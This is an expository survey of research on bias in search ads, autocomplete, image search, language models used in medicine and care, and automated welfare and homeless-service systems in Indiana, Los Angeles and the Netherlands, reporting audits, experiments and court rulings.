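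This happened because individual Black names are rarer, so fewer people search for each one. Google can judge an advert only after a certain number of searches. It tended to judge these adverts poor and stop showing them, and it did so sooner for common names. Suppose, for example, that there are 300 Black people and 3,000 white people, and that it takes 100 people from each group for the system to detect that an advert is unwelcome. A third of the Black group will see the advert, but only about 3% of the white group. Lambrecht and Tucker, who give this example, found the same pattern in a second campaign, which used searches related to religious discrimination.

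This could help explain why Instant Checkmate's adverts appeared much more often beside Black-associated names on Google, but it does not show what happened in 2012, when another company was paying and several wordings were competing. Separating the explanations would require click rates, which Sweeney could not see.

### Suggested keywords for advertisers

Eight years after the results for "black girls" changed, Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to buy, still linked the phrase with pornography. When The Markup entered "Black girls" in July 2020, the tool returned 435 suggestions. Google's own filter labelled 203 of them "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and the equivalent phrases for boys also returned mostly pornographic terms, while "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

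Google called the language offensive and said its filter had failed. It added that it would not necessarily have approved adverts using the suggested terms. Because the Keyword Planner is for marketers, far fewer people would have seen these lists than saw the 2011 search results. The lists still did practical harm, because the tool gave little help to a company trying to reach Black girls with a book or a coding class.

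The count of 203 is useful because it uses Google's own judgement of what was adult. The comparison with white children is harder to interpret because Google did not explain why the tool made no suggestions for them. A complete absence looks more like a block on the phrase than a lack of interest in it. If someone blocked the phrase, they protected white children from an association that the tool still made for everyone else.

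### Suggestions in the search box

Autocomplete, which completes a query as someone types, is easier to sample than search results because an auditor can ask the same question about many groups. Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, combined question words with group names, as in "why are blacks". They collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 groups and sorted them by the quality each mentioned. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people concerned their sexual attitudes.

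In a post for the Lancaster University research centre CASS, Baker reports that men, Black people and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes (CASS's *In the press*). Men's place on that list shows the limits of counting negative suggestions. Questions about why men are lazy and why gay people are disgusting would each count as one, although the second repeats the kind of contempt that has deprived gay people of jobs and safety.

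Baker and Potts, quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, said that the suggested questions appear because many people have typed them before, and that clicks on a suggestion then keep it in place. They could not check this against Google's records, but they proposed letting users flag offensive suggestions for removal. In May 2013, a German court said that Google must ensure its suggestions were not offensive or defamatory, according to CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’*.

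*Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), by Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, compared search suggestions collected from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo between January and May 2021. The researchers searched anonymously so that the suggestions would mainly reflect other people's queries. The three engines often produced similar stereotypes, but most of the negative ones came from Yahoo, and Google had turned suggestions off for some groups. This difference suggests that offensive completions depend on whether a company decides to suppress them as well as on what the public types.

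Leidinger and Rogers studied these decisions directly in 2023, using the same three search engines. They matched their social groups to the protected groups listed in Google's moderation policy, which makes it possible to see whether some groups get more protection than others. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) extends this work to Baidu, China's main search engine. Google and Baidu suppressed or altered queries in different ways, and negative suggestions still appeared for every kind of social group.

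The same questions can test the language models that now write answers at the top of many results pages. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) describes an audit of seven models that combined 12 openings, such as "Why do" and "What should", with more than 170 groups, making over 2,000 prompts for each model. Auditors of AI-written answers have to judge whole sentences, and the wording may differ each time someone asks, so a single screenshot is even weaker evidence about these answers than it was about ten links in 2011.

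### Pictures of "beautiful" and "ugly" women

In 2016 three Brazilian researchers, Camila Souza Araujo, Wagner Meira Jr. and Virgilio Almeida, studied image search results for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman". They covered Google and Bing, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Study Reveals Disproportionate Image Results of Black Women*. The news site ATTN: gives their figures for the United States.

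| | "Beautiful" women | "Ugly woman" |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | about 60% |
| Black | not reported | about 30% |
| Approximate age | 19 to 28 | 30 to 50 |

Black people make up roughly 13% of the American population, so they were heavily over-represented among the "ugly" pictures. The 80% figure is harder to judge because it is close to the white share of the population if white Hispanic people are counted as white, but well above it if they are not. The age gap can be judged without population figures, because the searches returned women over 30 as examples of ugliness and women under 30 as examples of beauty.

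Pages that use these words help to produce such results. A photograph can come up for "ugly woman" because someone wrote the phrase beside it, perhaps in an article about prejudice. Still, Almeida was less willing than Baker and Potts to absolve the search companies. If the pattern appeared on more than one engine, that would suggest the web's content was a shared cause, but two companies that rank pictures in similar ways could also make the same mistake.

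### Repeating an audit

Companies often respond to an audit by blocking the queries that embarrassed them. After The Markup contacted Google in 2020, the Keyword Planner stopped returning suggestions for any phrase that combined a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". Google had done something similar with its photo software, which was found in 2015 to label pictures of Black people as gorillas. In 2018, Wired reported that Google had stopped the software from returning any image labelled "gorilla". These blocks prevent the offensive results but leave the underlying association in place, and it can reappear in an unpatched product. They also make products less useful, since marketers using the Keyword Planner lose the harmless suggestions along with the pornographic ones.

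A repeat search may find nothing wrong only because someone has patched that query. Auditors can partly overcome this problem by searching more widely. In "recursive algorithm interrogation", the method named in the title of *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026), researchers enter each suggestion as a new query and follow the suggestions that come back. This leads them to phrases they would not have thought of and that the company may not have blocked.

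Outside auditors can also collect evidence before they publish. Sweeney expected the adverts to change after the findings were announced, so ran the 2,184 names again beforehand, 50 times each, across 30 websites. Sweeney thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

Clearing a browser's history, as Sweeney did, makes searches easier to compare, but it shows what Google returns to someone it has little data on. To learn what people actually see, researchers would need results from many users' own accounts and devices, collected over time.

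A company can make its system harder to audit. In 2021 The Markup investigated which hateful phrases Google blocked when advertisers searched for YouTube videos to advertise on. Reporters could identify blocked phrases because Google's software responded to them differently than to phrases with no matching videos. *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) reports that Google blocked 11 more phrases after the reporters asked about those it had missed. For these 11, the software gave the same response it gives to gibberish, so nobody repeating the test could tell a deliberate block from an empty result.

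## Controlled experiments with search images and language models

An outside audit can show that search results are skewed, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. An audit of real patients can't easily separate the effect of being homeless from the effects of everything that tends to come with it. Controlled experiments avoid both problems because the researchers choose what differs. Some experiments randomly assign people to see different search results, then ask what they believe. Others give a language model several copies of one case that differ only in the person's group, then compare the answers.

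### What search images do to viewers

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, what share of the people in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the workers viewed a page of image results for the same occupation, with a gender mix chosen by the researchers, and answered again. Extra questions about education and prestige helped hide the study's purpose.

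The pictures had a small effect. In the researchers' statistical model, a person's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.80 and the share of women in the pictures had a weight of 0.07. Replacing a page that is 20% women with one that is 50% women would raise the estimate by about 2 percentage points. The paper describes the effect as a shift of about 7%, but the estimate would rise by 7 points only if a page with no women were replaced with a page with no men. The two-week gap came before people saw the pictures, so the experiment measured only an immediate effect.

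In another of their experiments, participants who chose an image of an occupation for a business presentation tended to pick someone of the gender that dominates that occupation. They also rated pages of stereotypical results as better. A company that ranks images by user satisfaction therefore has a reason to keep the stereotypes.

Pictures had much more influence when people knew nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans staged Google pages for four obscure trades, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). On some pages 90% of the people were men, roughly the proportion Google had returned for the word "person" in Hungary or Turkey. On others half were men, roughly the proportion in Iceland or Finland. Participants chose a woman as the more likely member of the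 trade in 31% of answers after seeing a male-dominated page, compared with 58% after a balanced one.

Participants then saw photographs of a man and a woman and chose one to hire. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after a male-dominated page and 64% after a balanced one. In another experiment, with 128 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio compared pages that were 90% men with pages that were 70% women, and the gap in hiring choices grew to about 33 percentage points.

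These effects are large, but participants answered within minutes and had no CVs to read. Each participant also saw both kinds of page, which made the study's purpose easier to guess. Someone hiring a nurse or an engineer has years of other impressions, so the small effect Kay and colleagues found is probably a better guide for familiar jobs.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans for *Online images amplify gender bias*, and 423 completed the experiment. Participants looked up 22 occupations using either Google Images or written articles in Google News and uploaded a description of each, except for a control group that looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women (−1) or men (1).

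Ignoring direction, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either the text or control group, which did not differ from each other. Some differences were larger than this average, such as for "model", which was rated −0.62 after images and −0.32 after text. Images had a stronger effect partly because a photograph of a doctor usually shows gender, which an article can leave out.

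The researchers also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later. But the immediate difference between the image and text groups could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is. The three-day finding is based on reaction times, so it does not show that participants' stated beliefs lasted as long.

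Three of the same researchers later turned to age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports an experiment with 459 people in which searching for images of occupations strengthened the association of women with youth and affected whom participants preferred to hire. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, people who had uploaded a picture of a man in an occupation guessed that others in that occupation were more than half a year older. That is a slight change from one session, but Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may add up, as a theory about television viewing predicts. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

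### Changing only the patient

Swapped-identity tests of language models rest on an idea called counterfactual fairness. Let A be a person's group, X everything else about them, and Ŷ(a) the system's output when the group is set to a. The system is fair to that person if, for every possible output y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

In other words, turning Mrs Smith into Mr Smith should not change the chance of any answer.

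Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in emergency medicine in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had one version with no social description and 23 with a label such as Black, homeless, transgender or high-income. Nine other models answered four questions about every version, giving 432,000 answers. The models were GPT-4o, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and two from Microsoft's Phi-3 family.

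The table shows how much the labels changed the answers. The gap is the absolute difference between a labelled group's average answer and the unlabelled version's average answer, expressed as a percentage of the scale and averaged over all groups.

| Question | Models with significant differences | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
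| Which further tests? | 4 of 9 | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
| Send home, observe or admit? | 7 of 9 | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

Only the mental health question produced large gaps. Most models showed no significant difference on urgency or tests, and gaps of 1% or 2% are weak evidence by themselves. The score uses absolute differences, which never cancel out, so random variation alone produces a score above zero. The researchers did not repeat the prompts to see how much a model's answers varied.

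The labels sometimes led to more care and sometimes to less. Across all the models, patients labelled Black, homeless or transgender were slightly more likely to be rated urgent and recommended for admission. Patients labelled rich got more recommendations for advanced scans, and those labelled poor got fewer. An unnecessary admission takes up a patient's time and money, which is a different harm from missing a needed scan.

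One case described a 45-year-old who had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment once the note described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, although two doctors saw no reason for one. The label "heterosexual" had the same effect in this case and in four of the five examples the paper prints, so some of the effect comes from mentioning sexuality at all. Overall, though, the models recommended assessments more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients.

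Omar and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its mental health recommendations. It openly cited the patient's group in 30 of them and withdrew 20 of those. The researchers see this as evidence that bias drove the original answers, but the evidence is weak. A language model may retract an answer whenever someone challenges it, and the researchers did not challenge any sound recommendations for comparison.

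The final version of the study, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real. The researchers also compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically warranted. The comparison with doctors makes this stronger evidence than the earlier version, because it shows that the labelled answers were wrong, not just different.

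### Case notes for Mr and Mrs Smith

Care services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarise case notes, which can span decades. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from the records of a London council and used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the gender reversed. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both released in 2019.

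Each term appeared equally often in the male and female notes, so any difference in the summaries came from the model.

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. It also used blunter language for men's problems. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. The text Gemma generated from one set of notes described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The text it generated from the same notes with the gender changed described a woman who was independent and could look after herself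 "despite her limitations".

A model might produce such differences by inventing illnesses for men, so Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes. The search found only 18 inventions in all the summaries, and the women's summaries had mostly left out information.

Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Councils allocate care by need, so a blunt account of illness is more likely to help a man get it. Measuring only tone could therefore lead someone to conclude, mistakenly, that the model was biased against men.

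Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any measure. With more than 7,000 summaries per model, a small sample is unlikely to explain this. However, Llama 3 had also prepared both versions of every note, which may have worked in its favour, and Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. The older models gave mixed results. BART used more subjective language about men, but its summary for one woman added that she made "unwise decisions about her care needs", while the summary for the matching man did not.

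### Names on a CV

In the 2025 study of age and gender, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 17,300 CVs for each gender, using 16 female and 16 male names across 54 occupations, and then score them from 1 to 100. ChatGPT gave the women less experience and made them 1.6 years younger on average, as Walsh reports in an article for the University of California. It also scored the women's CVs lower and rated older men highest.

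The CVs that ChatGPT scored differed in content, so the women's lower scores may partly reflect experience that ChatGPT had left out. That would matter most to a woman who asks a chatbot to draft her CV and doesn't correct its assumptions. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank CVs that applicants wrote themselves would need a separate test in which only the name changes.

### Other models and null results

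*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias (93.7%) found it. This probably overstates how common the problem is, because a study that tests several models and many outcomes will usually find a difference somewhere. Rickman's study, for example, would count as positive despite its null result for Llama 3.

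Results also vary by trait and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found effects of sex, ethnicity, income and insurance more often than of education. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. In *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2025), models given ethical dilemmas chose the utilitarian option, the one with the greatest overall benefit, in 17.0% of answers when the case involved a billionaire and 6.7% when it involved a Black transgender woman.

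Two studies from 2026 extended this design. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined sex and race in combination in emergency triage, whereas Omar and colleagues had varied one label at a time. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, varied both the patient's description and the amount of clinical detail in 100 invented cases. Varying the detail is useful because a model may rely more on a label when a note contains little else.

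The models in the two main health and care studies date from 2024 or earlier. Their developers have since released newer ones, but the old ones may still be in use. Anyone can download Llama, Gemma, Qwen2 or Phi-3, so a hospital or council can keep running a copy for years, whereas OpenAI runs GPT-4o itself and can withdraw it.

Newer models are not reliably better. In Rickman's test, Gemma showed more gender differences than two models five years older. But its successor, Gemma 2 9B, had the smallest gap on mental health in the emergency cases. A buyer would therefore have to test the specific version on the intended task.

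### From an altered case to a harmed person

These tests show that a label can change a model's answer, but estimating harm also requires knowing how often the label appears and how often doctors follow the model's recommendations. Suppose a hospital's notes mention homelessness for 200 emergency patients a year. If the label raises the share of these patients who get a needless recommendation for a mental health assessment from 5% to 30%, it causes 50 extra recommendations. If doctors follow one in five of those, 10 patients have an assessment they didn't need. The experiment measures only the rise from 5% to 30%, so the hospital would have to find the other two figures itself.

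The altered cases may also differ from the ones that staff usually see. Rickman had to leave out notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because reversing the gender would not produce a comparable situation, and notes of more than 500 words, which were too long for the computer. A label is also sometimes medically relevant. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about it, though that hardly justifies a psychiatric assessment for a strained back.

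Staff can correct an inappropriate recommendation more easily than an omission. A doctor can see that a mental health assessment is an odd response to a back injury and ignore it. A social worker who reads that a woman had "health complications" can't tell that the notes said delirium and a chest infection without opening the full record, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary. Rickman expects in-person assessments to reduce the effect on care but not remove it. The omissions in Gemma's summaries could therefore do more harm than their size suggests, though nobody has measured whether women get less care as a result.

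Researchers could measure how a model's output affects staff by giving it to some and not others, then comparing their decisions, as they have with a risk score in a child protection agency. After publishing their results, Omar's team planned to try models in hospitals, according to SciTechDaily.

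## Fieldwork in automated welfare and homeless services

Tests with altered cases measure only the model's output. To learn what happens to people afterwards, Virginia Eubanks interviewed people who had claimed benefits or waited for housing, the staff who handled their cases, and the officials behind the systems. She spent a year reporting on the Allegheny County case alone (Eubanks, 2018). Russell-Prywata notes in *Book review* that *Automating Inequality* is built around people's stories but also draws on statistics.

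### How Indiana replaced its caseworkers

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, hired a group of companies led by IBM to modernise applications for food stamps (SNAP), cash assistance for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Daniels wanted to reduce fraud and costs, and to let people apply without visiting an office. Published figures for the value of the ten-year contract range from $1.16 billion to $1.4 billion, and the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) gives $1.3 billion.

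Before the new system, local caseworkers met families in person and guided them through the whole process. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that the state moved about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees to IBM's call centres, where a computer queued tasks and applicants spoke to a different person each time they rang. State officials still made the final decision on eligibility. The new system mainly changed how hard it was for people to prove that they qualified.

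Applicants might need 20 or 30 documents, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. If one was missing at the deadline, the agency refused the application or stopped the benefits. It then sent a notice that gave a standard reason, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", but didn't name the missing document. People whose faxes the processing centre had lost would get the same notice as people who had sent nothing. Wu and Meyer, citing Eubanks's book, report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009.

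New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* recounts the case of Omega Young, who had cancer when she lost her food stamps, health cover and transport to appointments for "failure to cooperate". She won her benefits back on 2 March 2009, the day after she died.

In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the denial notices violated due process because people could not prepare an appeal without knowing what they had failed to supply. However, the court allowed the agency to keep refusing food stamps for failure to cooperate. It also ruled that Sheila Perdue, a disabled claimant, had a right to reasonable accommodations, though not necessarily to a caseworker.

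Eubanks's *Want to Cut Welfare?* in The Nation reports that by 2009 more than a million Indiana residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, and that denials were 54% higher than in the previous three years. The increase matters more than the total, because an agency always turns down some ineligible people. If the million covers all denials, about 650,000 would have been normal over the same length of time, which leaves about 350,000 extra. Automation cannot account for all of the extra denials, because a recession was also pushing more people to apply. IBM's system started in October 2007 and reached 59 of the state's 92 counties, which had 48% of its caseload.

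Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. Local offices resumed determining eligibility, and the state and IBM sued each other. In 2012 a trial judge wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case" and ordered the state to pay IBM about $50 million. Higher courts then found that IBM had breached the contract. In 2017 another judge set the damages at $128 million, or about $78 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *IBM awarded post-judgment interest to 2017 in long-running dispute*. The damages compensated the state, not the people who had gone without food or medicine. The state's supreme court upheld the award in 2019. The state's lawyers put the total with interest at $96 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Supreme Court reduces interest for IBM in dispute with state*. The Court of Appeals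 of Indiana (2020) later issued a further opinion in the case.

### Automation, recession or intent?

Eubanks argues that such tools continue an old American practice of treating poor people as suspects and discouraging them from asking for help. She calls the result the "digital poorhouse", after the poorhouses where nineteenth-century counties housed people who needed relief. She also thinks Allegheny County's child welfare score singles out poor families, though the county disputes this. She doesn't think the technology is harmful in itself. Nor does she idealise caseworkers, since until the 1960s white caseworkers used vague rules about "suitable" homes to keep Black families off welfare.

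For Indiana she goes further and asks whether modernisation was a "Trojan horse" for cutting benefits and public jobs. She has some evidence. Daniels called the old system wasteful and often fraudulent, although by the state's own figures only 5.3% of food stamp money was misspent in 2005. Florida and Texas had already tried similar systems with similar results, and in Texas the contractor wrongly ended 6,000 children's Medicaid cases. But Daniels cancelled the project once it had plainly failed. The record is stronger evidence of indifference to foreseeable harm than of a plan to cause it.

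IBM's system never reached a third of the counties, which makes it easier to test whether automation caused the losses. Suppose that during a recession food stamp enrolment rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in an automated county, and from 1,000 to 1,200 in a county that kept its caseworkers. Although its enrolment rose, the automated county has 15% fewer recipients than if it had grown as fast as the other county (1,020 / 1,200 = 0.85). Wu and Meyer made this kind of comparison using records on nearly 3 million people, leaving out the two most populous counties because they were too unlike the rest.

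| Programme | How often people renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Remaining gap after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3% (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

The losses were largest where people had to renew most often. The same pattern appeared among people who had been receiving all three benefits, so differences between the programmes' recipients do not explain it.

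The recession doesn't explain the losses either. Unemployment followed similar trends in both sets of counties, and the results barely changed when Wu and Meyer excluded the 26 counties hit hardest by the 2008 floods. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, stayed almost level. Statewide and federal policies applied in every county, so they could explain the gap only if they affected the automated counties differently.

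The comparison cannot separate the effects of the new system's parts, because software, a private contractor, call centres and less tolerance for mistakes all arrived together. A state could separate them by giving some counties online forms while keeping their caseworkers, and giving others both the forms and the call centres, with the same rules about missing documents in both groups.

Wu and Meyer also found that the people the system deterred from applying for food stamps tended to be better off, while those who dropped out later tended to be poorer. People leaving the programme in automated counties had 7.9% lower past incomes than expected, and 5.1% higher rates of disability. Averaged over everyone still enrolled, the two effects made the programme look slightly better targeted. Overpayments also fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who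 left the rolls were probably ineligible. This counts in the state's favour, but does little to justify a system that lost so many of its neediest recipients at renewal.

### Scoring homeless people in Los Angeles

Los Angeles had far too few homes for its homeless population, and federal funding rules required it to prioritize the most vulnerable. From 2013 it used a survey created by two consulting groups, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). A case manager read out the questions. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes 34 items, mostly yes-or-no, that produced a score from 0 to 17. The points followed a fixed rule that was not learned from data. When a home came free, staff called matchers looked for people who met the building's criteria, starting with those who scored 17, 16 or 15.

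The questions were intimate, and *Street-Level AI* (2025) lists items on exchanging sex for money, running drugs, misusing painkillers, legal trouble, disability and past trauma. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that staff stored the answers in a shared database with each person's demographic details and location. Staff had instructions not to volunteer the score or even mention the scoring. Eubanks's comparison with older forms of relief is persuasive here because people improved their chances of getting a home by admitting to things that could also get them into trouble.

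The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) analysed more than 130,000 surveys used to score people for housing. It describes Chantel Jones, who lived in a shelter on Skid Row and scored too low for housing the first time she took the survey. Some years later she took it again with a case manager she trusted more, and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio flat. The table gives the share of each group whose 2021 scores put them in the highest-priority band.

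| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |

The scores alone can't show whether white homeless people really are more vulnerable, which would make these gaps fair, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor, told The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their dealings with doctors or police, which would lower their scores. That would be the kind of label bias found in the hospital score, with disclosure rather than spending standing in for need. Culhane also compared the survey's predictions to flipping a coin. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) finds that the VI-SPDAT tended to score white clients higher in Allegheny County too, and cites a 2018 county analysis in which scores did not significantly predict who would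 return to homeless services.

The gap's effect on who got a home is less clear. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) found Black people slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes, and Latino people slightly under-represented. LAHSA's placement data also combined people whom matchers had housed with people who had found a home themselves. Staff did not always trust the scores, and one matcher described case managers who were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17".

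One of the VI-SPDAT's two creators announced in 2020 that it would phase out the survey. LAHSA worked with two universities for three years on a replacement, which USC Today's *Report combines social work, AI to address racial bias in housing* presented as a way to eliminate racial bias in allocation. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reported that by early 2024 the agency had stopped requiring scores for temporary housing but kept them for permanent homes. LA County HSH's training notice *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) describes a 19-item survey that has replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults. The new survey is shorter, but only scores from daily use can show whether it treats the groups more equally.

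The agency running the matching system is also changing. In June 2026 the federal housing department suspended LAHSA from federal funding. According to LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026), the suspension put help for 7,545 households at risk. A settlement approved in November requires Los Angeles County to take over both the database and the matching system by the end of 2027 (Hall, 2026, *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD*).

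### What a ranking can do when homes are scarce

A better survey could change who gets a home, but it would not add any homes. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, ask what ranking does under such a shortage, even when nobody discriminates between people of the same rank. They compare two rules for sharing out B places. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets a place before anyone in the next, and if the places run out partway through a category, its members have equal chances. Under weighting, each category gets a fixed share w of the places. In a category of n people, each person's chance is then

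P = min(1, w × B / n)

They applied both rules to shelter data from a large North American city, ranking families above single adults. With 468 places, enough for 5% of the people, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. Refugees would have a 26% better chance of getting a place, although the gap would look small to an official. Reserving 30% of the places for single adults would cut this advantage to 13%, but would give about 140 places to single adults instead of families.

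The same arithmetic applies to the Los Angeles scores. If 1,000 white and 1,000 Black young adults were scored, and each group reached the top band at its 2021 rate, 200 homes shared at random within that band would go to about 119 white people and 81 Black people. A lottery among all 2,000 would give everyone a 10% chance of a home and require no questions about drugs or sex. As with places in a care programme, the case for a lottery depends on how well the score measures need.

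A ranking can also miss people whose needs are urgent. A Los Angeles housing organisation gave the example of a client with terminal cancer who had not been homeless for long and so might have scored low. In such cases, its staff lobbied LAHSA directly.

### People who leave no record

Everyone in The Markup's data had at least met with a case manager, and a fraud score covers only people who have made a claim. Many eligible people never reach either stage. Eubanks wrote around 2015 that only three-quarters of Americans eligible for food stamps received them.

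Interviews and public meetings can show why people give up. At a meeting in Muncie, Indiana, in May 2008, Dionna McGairk, who is deaf, said that call centre staff did not understand her telephone relay service and told her to get help. Other applicants used up their mobile phone minutes on hold, then lost their benefits because they couldn't take the return call. Jamie Andree, a legal aid lawyer, told Eubanks that most people stop getting medical care while they wait for a decision, so even those who win an appeal may have lost a year of treatment. Enrolment records would show only that these people were not enrolled for a time. Wu and Meyer could see that fewer people joined each programme, but not who had tried to join.

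Nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful denials from such accounts. Dozens of claimants spoke in Muncie before an audience of 500, but people whose applications had gone smoothly had little reason to come. If 40 speakers described wrongful denials, the county could have had 50 such cases or 5,000. Wu and Meyer needed the state's records to measure the losses, and they relied partly on Eubanks's interviews and documents to explain them.

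## Official inquiries and court rulings on automated benefits

Claimants can rarely make a government disclose the rules its automated systems use, but courts, regulators and commissions of inquiry can order agencies to produce files and officials to answer questions. In July 2017 the Dutch tax service told the country's data protection authority that it did not use nationality to choose which childcare benefit claimants to check. In April 2019, the month investigators first visited its offices, the head of its benefits division admitted that this answer was wrong or incomplete.

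Official inquiries and courts mostly test whether a system was legal. Judges ask whether the agency had the authority to act, whether it gave people a fair chance to reply, and whether it intruded on them more than it needed to. They can answer these questions without comparing error rates between groups, so a court may strike down a system without learning whether it treated one group worse than another.

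Access to evidence seems to matter a great deal in formal disputes. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Claimants who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had finished, and those who got none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this probably reflects which cases reach court. The coding also favours the result, because a case counted as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage.

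Stewart proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs before they sue. A rejected claimant could, for example, change the nationality on the form and check whether the score differed, without seeing the code. Experiments that change one detail of a patient's notes use the same method.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits score

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax service pays it in advance and checks many claims later, so a parent who fails a check may have to repay money already spent on childcare. From 2011, politicians pushed the service to look harder for fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

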